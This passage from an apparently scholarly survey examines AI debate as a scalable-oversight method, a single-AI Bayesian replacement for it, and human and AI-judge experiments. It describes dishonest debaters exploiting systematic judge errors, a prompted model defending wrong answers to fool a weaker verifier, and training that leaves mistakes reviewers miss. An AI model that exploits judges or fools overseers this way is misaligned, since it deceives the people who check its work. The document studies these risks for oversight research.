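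Checking a matrix product is a task of the second kind. Suppose the AI claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B. The person picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong product passes at most half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one full multiplication, allowing the same total effort for each:

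| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |

Only the five checks meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. But Zhang and colleagues chose the human reliability figures as an illustration, and the full multiplication also meets both targets if they halve its assumed mental load.

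Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people. Measuring how often they perform checks correctly on average wouldn't be enough to establish c, because c has to hold against every AI, including one that supplies accurate records in a layout designed to confuse people.

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questions another, without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without changes, and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same 513 questions with GPT-5.5 as the prover, accepting 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. When the experimenters told Sonnet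 to defend a wrong answer on the science questions, it fooled Haiku 6% of the time, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could easily be chance. The simulations suggest that how well questioning works without prescribed checks depends on how well the verifier understands the subject.

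## When a guarantee about debate carries over to an AI's prior

Let X be the set of people for whom debate works, and let Q be a single AI whose prior covers only people in X. The replacement argument shows that Q's expected performance under that prior is at least as good as debate's. Whether a real person does as well as the prior predicts depends on several further conditions, some much harder to meet than others.

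### Better on average, worse for some people

Suppose Q assigns equal probability to a person being a checker, who checks advice before acting on it, or a truster, who doesn't. Both are in X. Q can simulate a debate for the person or give a short recommendation. Checkers do best with the recommendation because it saves them time and they catch any mistakes, but trusters act on the mistakes.

| Strategy | Value for a checker | Value for a truster | Average | Lowest |
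|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated debate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Short recommendation | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.65 |

Q prefers the recommendation, and a truster ends up worse off than in a debate. This happens even though neither Q's prior nor its reasoning is faulty. Q would make the same choice whenever it assigned checkers a probability above 3/7 (about 43%).

How much one person can lose depends on how probable Q thought that kind of person was. Let w be that probability and x the value the person gets. Nobody else can get more than 1, so if the average is at least v, then wx + (1 − w) ≥ v, and therefore

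x ≥ 1 − (1 − v)/w.

With v = 0.80 and w = 0.5, the person gets at least 0.60. Once w falls to 0.2, the bound is zero. A realistic prior would spread its probability over thousands of kinds of people, so a guarantee about the average would ensure nothing for any one kind.

A defender of Q can point out that the average matters too. Among 1,000 people, half of them trusters, switching from debates to recommendations means the checkers gain a total of 500 × 0.20 = 100 and the trusters lose 500 × 0.15 = 75. If Q's probabilities match how common each kind of person is, the group gains overall. But debate guaranteed 0.80 to each person, and half of them lose that guarantee in the switch.

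Q may also be able to find out whether it is advising a checker or a truster. If a few questions were enough to tell, it could give checkers the recommendation and trusters a debate, for an average of 0.90 with nobody below 0.80. Errors would bring back some of the harm, and trusters would average 0.785 if Q mistook one in ten of them for a checker.

### What it costs to protect everyone

Designers could instead have Q judge each strategy by the person in X for whom it works worst. Q would then look for the strategy s with the highest value of

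min V(s, h) over all h in X.

Debate is available and gives everyone in X at least v, so the strategy Q picks must also give them at least v. In the example, Q would compare 0.80 with 0.65 and stay with debate.

This rule ignores probabilities. If 99% of people were checkers, the recommendation would average 0.9965, but Q would still run debates worth 0.80. The rule is also very restrictive when X is large. People who judge debates well may respond badly to almost anything else, so nearly any message that isn't a debate would probably harm someone in X. A Q that protected everyone in X would almost always simulate debates, and would lose most of its advantage over debate.

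Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, take a position between the average and the worst case. They want an AI system to check each proposed action for harm before carrying it out, without knowing which hypothesis about the world is true. Their method looks for cautious hypotheses that are still plausible given the evidence, and uses them to bound the probability of harm under the true one. A simple version applied to Q might ignore any kind of person with a probability below 5%. Q would protect trusters until it was nearly sure it was advising a checker, and then switch to recommendations. Occasionally it would mistake a truster for a checker, and that person would still lose.

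Caution can also leave people without an answer. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, is designing an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. In an example from its *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, but withholds this figure because it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would cause harm. Few people would object in this case, but a system that couldn't tell a poisoner from a doctor might withhold the same information from both.

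### When the prior leaves out the real person

Suppose the real person sides with whoever sounds more confident, even after an honest debater has shown why that is a mistake. This person isn't in X. Q calculates its average and minimum over other people, so neither protects this person.

Q's search for better strategies can make an error in its prior much more harmful. Suppose debate is worth 0.80, and Q knows this. Every alternative is really worth 0.70, but mistakes in Q's model of the person push each estimate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Q looks at the alternative with the highest estimate:

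| Alternatives considered | Typical highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Q usually stays with debate when it has ten alternatives, but with a thousand it usually switches, expecting to gain 0.06 and losing 0.10 instead. Searching more alternatives makes Q more confident in a bad choice. An AI with an accurate prior wouldn't have this problem, because its estimates would already allow for such errors.

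Q could demand a large margin before giving up debate, such as requiring an alternative to look at least 0.10 better. The chance that any of a thousand alternatives would pass is then only about 3%, but among a million, some almost certainly would. A margin therefore helps only if Q also limits its search, as Kosoy's later scheme does by choosing at random among the good questions.

### Learning what people want from a wrong model of them

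Q also has to learn what a person values from how they respond to advice. If Q is wrong about how well the person judges advice, it will draw the wrong conclusions about what they want.

The AI may never find out that its assumptions about a person are wrong. A man who picks the worst option for himself after every debate behaves exactly like a good judge with the opposite values. Kosoy's proposal to shut the AI down when evidence mounts against its assumptions wouldn't help him, because his behaviour fits those assumptions.

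Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about how bad this kind of ignorance can be. Whatever an AI does, there is some set of values by which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could produce. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions and suggests looking for a minimal set. The debate assumption is a candidate, but designers may disagree about how to write it. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

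Designers who have chosen a model of people also need to know how much harm a small error in it does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about an AI that watches someone act and looks for the reward that best explains the actions.

The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the AI's model predicts in every situation, but whose reward the AI gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model slightly, so that someone with one particular goal is vastly more likely to choose the exact angles the AI observed. Those angles cover such a narrow range that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes.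 But the observed actions are now overwhelming evidence for that goal, and an AI with the unchanged model misses it.

Such a person is very contrived, and the encouraging result rules them out. It assumes that a person's choices vary smoothly with their goals. More exactly, the logarithm of each action's probability has to be strongly concave in θ, the numbers that describe the reward. On average over possible observations, the squared error in the inferred θ is then at most

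(2/c) × D,

where c measures how strongly concave the function is, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the person's real choices and the model's predictions. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues also tested this on ten people, who played a game about landing a spacecraft. Many crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The AI inferred where each player was trying to land. Its estimates improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate, and a small error in the model never caused a very large error in the estimate.

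This is good news for anyone trying to improve a model of people, but it is less reassuring about Q. The bound limits the error in the inferred reward, and Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss. Q chooses what to say, so it partly chooses the environment in which its errors will matter. The experiment also did not include a search for strategies that looked good only because the model was wrong.

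Being wrong about the kind of mistakes a person makes seems especially harmful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer what they wanted. Assuming ordinary random mistakes when the person had some other bias harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An AI that doesn't know the person is short-sighted concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

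A judge may also misunderstand what the AI has done. In a well-known experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. They rewarded it, and the robot learned to hover. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the feedback to what the person believed had happened. They describe an event by its features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball, and assume that

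feedback = Σ bₖrₖ and true value = Σ fₖrₖ.

Here rₖ is how much the person values feature k, bₖ is how strongly they believe it is present, and fₖ is how strongly it is actually present. Suppose a person gives the hovering hand 5 points because they believe it is holding the ball. An AI with this information can infer that the person values holding the ball at 5 points and hovering at 0.

Some values will remain unknown. For example, if the robot scratches the table where the camera can't see, the person never believes there is a scratch, so we can't learn from their feedback how much they would mind one. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to account for every combination of features that can occur. Roughly, the person has to be able to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time.

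If the designers don't know exactly what the person believes, they can use a broader model, provided it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows. But making a model broader can bring back ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid while a person watches from below. The person's feedback determines what they value if the AI assumes that only the relative positions of hand and button matter, but not if it allows mirror-image positions to have different values. Similarly, enlarging X makes it more likely to include the real person but may leave Q less able to work out what that person wants.

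Lang and Forré suggest building such a model by using the internal features of a large language model and prompting a copy of it to think about each observation as a typical human evaluator would. They consider this copy the most speculative part of the idea, because it would need to have the evaluator's blind spots, and a model can talk like a person without representing things internally as that person does. They haven't tested the proposal.

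### Whether debate fails more gently

Debate makes the same assumption about people, so its guarantee also fails when a judge is outside X. Debate may still do less damage, though. If debate is worth 0.75 for someone instead of 0.80, that person loses 0.05. Q could cause a much larger loss by using the same small error to justify a strategy unlike debate.

In debate, a real judge gives the verdicts, so players who are wrong about what will persuade the judge will lose points and adjust. An AI with a fixed prior can't adjust if that prior assigns zero probability to the truth.

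But that same adjustment can make things worse, because players who learn what persuades a judge also learn which of the judge's mistakes they can exploit. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for AI systems that do safety research. Training such a system for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. If a judge misjudges 2% of arguments, a debater that can recognise those arguments might use them in nearly every debate. An opponent prevents this only when its reply would change the judge's mind.

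Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can handle evidence that shares a weakness well. Suppose ten experiments suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same measurement, that chance could be as high as 10%. Even if a debate established that each experiment was sound as far as anyone could tell, the judge could still be far too confident that the AI is safe. A single AI would make the same mistake if its prior included the assumption that people judge such debates correctly.

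Debate therefore fails less badly than Q when an opponent can correct the judge's mistake, but it offers little more protection if the judge is still mistaken after the opponent's best reply. Much of debate's advantage comes from limiting the AI to debates and letting a real person decide, and designers could impose both on a single AI.

### Predicting a debate without running it

In the replacement argument, Q can simulate both sides of a debate. The computation required depends on how skilled the simulated debaters have to be.

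Predicting who wins an ideal debate, in which neither side makes a mistake, can take a huge amount of computation. With eight turns and ten possible statements at each, there are 100 million possible debates. A search that always tried the best statement first could examine only about 20,000 of them, but it would need to know which statement was best. No shortcut is likely to work for every question, because ideal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. An AI that could always predict the winner quickly could solve all those problems quickly, which almost no complexity theorist believes is possible.

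Real debaters aren't ideal either, so to match them Q only has to write what they would write. If they make eight statements of 100 words each, Q writes 800 words and then either predicts the verdict or shows the text to the person, who decides. This takes about as much computation as having one network play both roles in a real debate.

For some questions, Q can skip the debate. Everyone in X sides with an honest player, so Q can predict the verdict by working out the right answer. If it has counted 4,212 drug reports that describe harm, it can predict that the answer 4,212 would win. But this doesn't work for predicting whether a commuter would prefer the bicycle, because the right answer depends on what he values. Q would have to ask him or have enough information about him to predict his response.

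Another shortcut is to train a network to predict verdicts from the question alone, as the predictor in Hubinger's market making does. The network would first need debates or arguments to train on, and it might predict poorly on new kinds of questions.

Kosoy's argument in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* doesn't depend on any of these shortcuts, because Q can always fall back on simulating a debate without knowing beforehand who would win. Limited computing power mainly affects how often Q can find something better than a debate.

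It also makes Q's prior harder to define. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Arithmetic determines whether a particular 600-digit number is prime, but an AI that hasn't finished checking still has to assign a probability to the number being prime. A usable prior for Q would have to cover the results of unfinished calculations as well as unknown people.

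### Giving a neural network a chosen prior

Designers of a small Bayesian program can write its prior as a list of numbers. A neural network has no such list, and Christiano pointed out that how it generalizes from examples depends on technical details of training.

One way around this is to generate the examples by simulation. For the AI that asks an adviser which of two repairs will work, designers could simulate millions of advisers, mixing reliable ones and guessers in the proportions they want the AI to expect. They could then train a network to predict whether each adviser's next advice will be right. Under the usual scoring rule for probabilities, the network scores best by giving the same answers as Bayes' rule. A network that learned this task perfectly would act as if it had the chosen prior.

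Researchers have done something similar with language models that infer a user's preferences from their choices. According to *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, ordinary models fall far short of ideal inference on this task. Training them to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions greatly improved how they updated their beliefs, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

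To train a network with a prior about debates, designers would need to simulate people listening to arguments, which is much harder than simulating an adviser who is right 95% of the time. Training would also determine the network's answers only on cases like the simulated ones. If the network then met an adviser who was wrong 90% of the time, nobody could predict what it would do.

Scientist AI is a more ambitious attempt. Bengio first proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a model of the world combined with a system that answers questions from it, both as close to Bayesian as possible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in more detail. The designers choose a prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions. They then train a network,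 the Predictor, to give the probabilities that follow from this prior and a fixed set of data. The measure of error reaches zero only when the network gives the right probability for every question it might face.

The dataset separates what people say from what is true. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that they wrote it. The Predictor must estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and it should learn to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers, which is meant to keep it from developing goals.

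Much of this is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-labelling system must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. They say the exact probabilities are intractable in general, and leave it to future work to measure how far the estimates of a network with limited computing power would be from them.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized networks with about the same error, and the second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one in a million such networks were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured either.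 The theorem also measures harm using the probabilities that follow from the chosen prior and the data. If those probabilities are wrong about the world, the bound may be wrong too, and Q's average has the same weakness.

Critics doubt that networks can learn well enough. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that after 50 years of development, networks still learn many orders of magnitude more slowly than an ideal Bayesian. It suggests having them propose inferences that ordinary software can check. This would catch mistakes in reasoning, but the designers would still have to choose the prior. Funding is another obstacle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the long-term plan departs from the standard way of building language models and trains its main parts from scratch. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the project, notes that doing this at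 full scale would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about $35 million.

Even a working Predictor wouldn't have the prior that Kosoy's argument requires. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, while Q's prior rules out everyone who judges debates badly. But the Predictor can answer questions of the form "how likely is y, given x?", so designers could try putting the assumption about judges into x instead of training a new network each time they change the assumption.

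This could go wrong if the data contradict the assumption. Suppose the Predictor's data include 1,000 debates in which one player seemed honest, and judges sided with that player in only 700. If the Predictor is told to assume that people always judge such debates correctly, it has to explain the other 300 verdicts some other way. It might conclude that both players were lying, or that the accepted answers were wrong. It would then use those conclusions when giving advice.

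## Whether people judge debates as well as the assumption requires

Debate and its single-AI replacement both depend on people reaching the right verdict when at least one debater is honest. Nobody expects people to do this every time, so a usable assumption has to allow for some mistakes. Researchers have studied how many mistakes a debate could tolerate, and recent experiments measure how many mistakes people actually make.

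### How much human error a debate can tolerate

Writing for UK AISI in 2025, Irving described the human as an oracle that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Random mistakes average out if enough people answer, but systematic errors don't, because most people share them. The only way to avoid a systematic error is to reach the conclusion through other questions that people answer better.

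Irving proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. To make debate safe under this assumption, he changes the rules to favour Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. Alice can still win if her argument holds up despite the replacements. An argument that rests on one person's reading of one clinical trial would fail, because Bob could replace that reading, but an argument from dozens of trials might survive. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice wins at equilibrium exactly when there is an argument that holds up despite the replacements. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

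Bob's set is too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, whenever a question comes up, whether it would replace the answer. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it replaces answers too often. But the copy would need to have planned for the whole debate in advance.

The guarantee also depends on which questions are used to calculate the error rate, ε. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of the million questions they would ordinarily face, so ε is 1%. Trained debaters might steer every debate towards those 10,000, and then the human answers that decide debates could all be wrong. Researchers can observe the questions that trained debaters put to people, so they could define ε over those instead. They would still be assuming that people answer 99% of those questions correctly, though the questions may be very strange.

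In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε, since experiments can't measure how often people are wrong about questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving suggested two methods. When a team of experts with plenty of time would give better answers, researchers could compare ordinary answers with theirs, provided they knew which questions to sample. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving acknowledged that the second method sets ε by what keeps the system competitive, not by what is safe. If the highest ε that allows useful work is 1% and people are wrong 3% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply.

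Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's replacements. He imagined a debate about one computer program, and an oracle that knows whether any program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to that one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could replace them all. Similarly, every question about one drug would fit easily within 1% of the questions people ask about medicine. This works only if Bob can choose his set after hearing the topic, which the version with the saved copy allows.

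Better training wouldn't solve the problem because, as Irving points out, systematic human bias could make the conclusions unsafe even if people carried out the full procedure without a debate to shorten it. He is particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. The designers of a single-AI replacement could adopt Irving's assumption with a prior that covers everyone who errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, but they too would have to answer Dai's question.

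### Debate compared with one-sided advice

To work around the lack of known answers, experimenters usually choose questions that they can answer but the judges can't. In the earliest tests, people answered questions about a story they didn't have time to read, and short debates didn't help them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with debaters who could read the story and judges who couldn't. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the mistakes in those consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. However, the judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate helps people who already believe something false.

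Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They analysed 507 judgements by people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that someone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that no one has. About half chose the false one. They then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

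Participants in the debate group then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants in the consultancy group questioned a single copy, which defended either the true statement or the false one. Everyone then chose again. Other participants took part in variations on the debate.

| Procedure | Number judged | Correct before | Correct at the end |
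|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related statement | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three people | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
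| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the debate group, 19 people corrected a wrong answer and 4 gave up a right one. After consultancy, 16 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. Debate raised confidence by less, from 58 to 68. In the table, only the gains for the debate group and the two kinds of voting were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

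The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate, because that group happened to start unusually low. People in the two discussion groups also gave an answer after reading a debate but before discussing it. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about 10 points.

Debate helped people who began with false general beliefs most, but they also had the most room to improve. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among people who began with true general beliefs rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

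Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had much stronger opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about it were true. The judges could question the AI advisers, both GPT-4o, over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. People with mainstream views also improved by 7 points with debate, but consultancy made them 7 points worse.

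Their results also show how persuasive one-sided advice can be. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, and judges who were right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Someone accepting an AI's advice therefore gives the AI little evidence about whether the advice was good, which was Kosoy's reason for bringing in debate.

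Among judges who began with a wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence corrected it after a debate, but only 33% of those who were very confident did. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, so even after debate their confidence was only a little more informative than always saying 50%.

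### What these accuracy figures mean for the assumption

In the commuter example, Kosoy's "nearly optimal" meant choosing well nine times in ten, and two debates raised the probability that the man cares most about fitness to 89%. If he chose well only 57.6% of the time, the rate in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the same two choices would raise it to 44%. At the 70% that Rahman and colleagues found, it would reach 62%. An AI whose prior assumed he chose well 90% of the time would be far too sure of what he wanted.

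More debates would help if the mistakes in them were independent. For a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, one verdict from a judge who is right 90% of the time makes that answer 90% likely. With a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, it would take eight verdicts, all agreeing, to reach 90%. The 57.6% comes from 92 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

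These results count against assuming that ordinary people judge today's debates nearly optimally. They can't show how people would respond to optimal advice, because the experiment didn't include any. The honest debater had 300 words, and may have left out or badly explained the fact that would have settled the question. The dishonest debater had the same limits, and a more capable version of either might have persuaded more people, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy would rise or fall as both improve.

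Some indirect evidence is discouraging. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Engels and others that compared four oversight games between AI systems of different ability. For a given gap in ability, the weaker system did best at debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the gap widened.

The questions also differ from those in Kosoy's scheme. Her assumption is about whether people choose well by their own values, and someone who is poor at judging facts about supersonic aircraft could still be good at working out whether to cycle to work. The questions may also have been too easy. Carro and colleagues used statements that take specialist knowledge to check but no long chain of reasoning, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* raises the possibility that for some questions even the best arguments are too complex for a judge to follow. On the other hand, the judges had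 little or no training, and the latter paper's analysis of their mistakes suggests that training and better software could improve on its results.

### When people already trust the AI

In most of these experiments, the judge had no reason to favour either side. Outside the laboratory, people will often know the AI's answer and expect it to be right. This matters especially for a single AI, which may simply recommend an answer when it predicts that a debate would add nothing.

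In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelance workers 48 questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of six points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

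The list didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all of them without doing any research. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including wrong ones, though it raised their confidence in right answers more. Many who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the answer. One participant wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Poor lists were part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

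An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues included very short debates. Its 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. The model was right 75% of the time on its own, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential study in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy produces a good team score, but it won't catch an AI's mistakes on questions the person can't already answer.

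Open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer, is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat. A person who always trusts an AI that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time. To improve on that, an opposing AI has to expose the wrong answers without talking the person out of the right ones. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a frontier model. They did not test debates longer than one turn, but Recchia also co-wrote a paper on debate itself, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

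Judges who start out neutral can be swayed too. In a study of 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

### Replacing one judge with a jury

If single judges are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use several. The mathematical case for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes this result as fragile, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong if each voter is right even slightly less than half the time.

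The two groups in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment fall on either side of 50% accuracy. One group was right 57.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 71 independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time. People who began with a false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after a debate, and a majority vote of 71 of them would be right about 17% of the time.

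Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting systematic errors in the judge, and they make a theoretical case that a jury of people with different weaknesses might prevent this. For example, if each of five judges is fooled by 10% of arguments, independently of the others, only about 0.9% of arguments will fool a majority.

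That is a large improvement against a debater who argues at random, but a smaller one against a debater who searches for an argument that works. Among 1,000 possible arguments, about 100 would fool a single judge and about nine would fool the jury, and a capable debater needs to find only one. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial. Carro and colleagues say their experiment doesn't address it, because their debaters had to defend whichever statement they received.

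To test voting, Carro and colleagues put people who had separately read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting. The people available for these groups were individually right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so a vote of three added about 4 points, which is close to what the Condorcet theorem predicts for three independent judges of that accuracy.

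Giving more weight to confident voters raised the result to 65.3%, but that is only 47 correct groups out of 72 instead of 45. There is better evidence that confidence after a debate predicts accuracy. Judges in the debate and discussion groups who put their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Developers could therefore discard verdicts from unsure judges, but at a confidence threshold of 85 they would keep only 28% of the verdicts.

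Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people who talked the question over for 3 to 10 minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Voting also did little to correct shared mistakes. When most members of a group had started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. Irving's ε is meant to allow for this kind of error.

Juries of AI models showed the problem more clearly. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and had them judge the debates. Seven copies did no better than three. Requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When the copies held a discussion but didn't have to agree, outvoted copies gave in 26% of the time if they were right and 18% of the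 time if they were wrong.

Mixed panels did better. Seven judges drawn from five models, each given a different personal background, improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. The experiment changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

### Using a model in place of a human judge

Most training experiments use an AI judge to save the cost of human ones, and in some comparisons AI judges appear more accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges instructed to take on the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without these instructions.

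An AI judge may score well only because it already knew the answer. When Carro and colleagues gave models no instructions about what to believe, the models chose the right statement about 80% of the time before reading any debate, while people chose it 48% of the time. The debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Such knowledge helps a judge on questions about supersonic aircraft, but not on the questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

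Debate seems to help an AI judge only when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. The earlier *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly when the judge and debaters could see the same information. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beats consultancy once the judge's ability passes a certain level. The debaters must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they have nothing to add. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results but call this reading tentative, because they didn't vary the gap directly.

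AI judges may also give too much weight to skilful argument. Oisin Suttle, a law lecturer at Maynooth University, tested AI models on legal cases. He says in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that the arguments put to the models substantially shaped their conclusions. People are persuadable too, but a model may be persuadable in different ways.

Carro and colleagues' experiment shows how different. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false general beliefs, it ended up right 51% of the time after debates, not far from the human figure of 58%. But the two moved in opposite directions when they started from a false belief:

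| Judge with a false general belief | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
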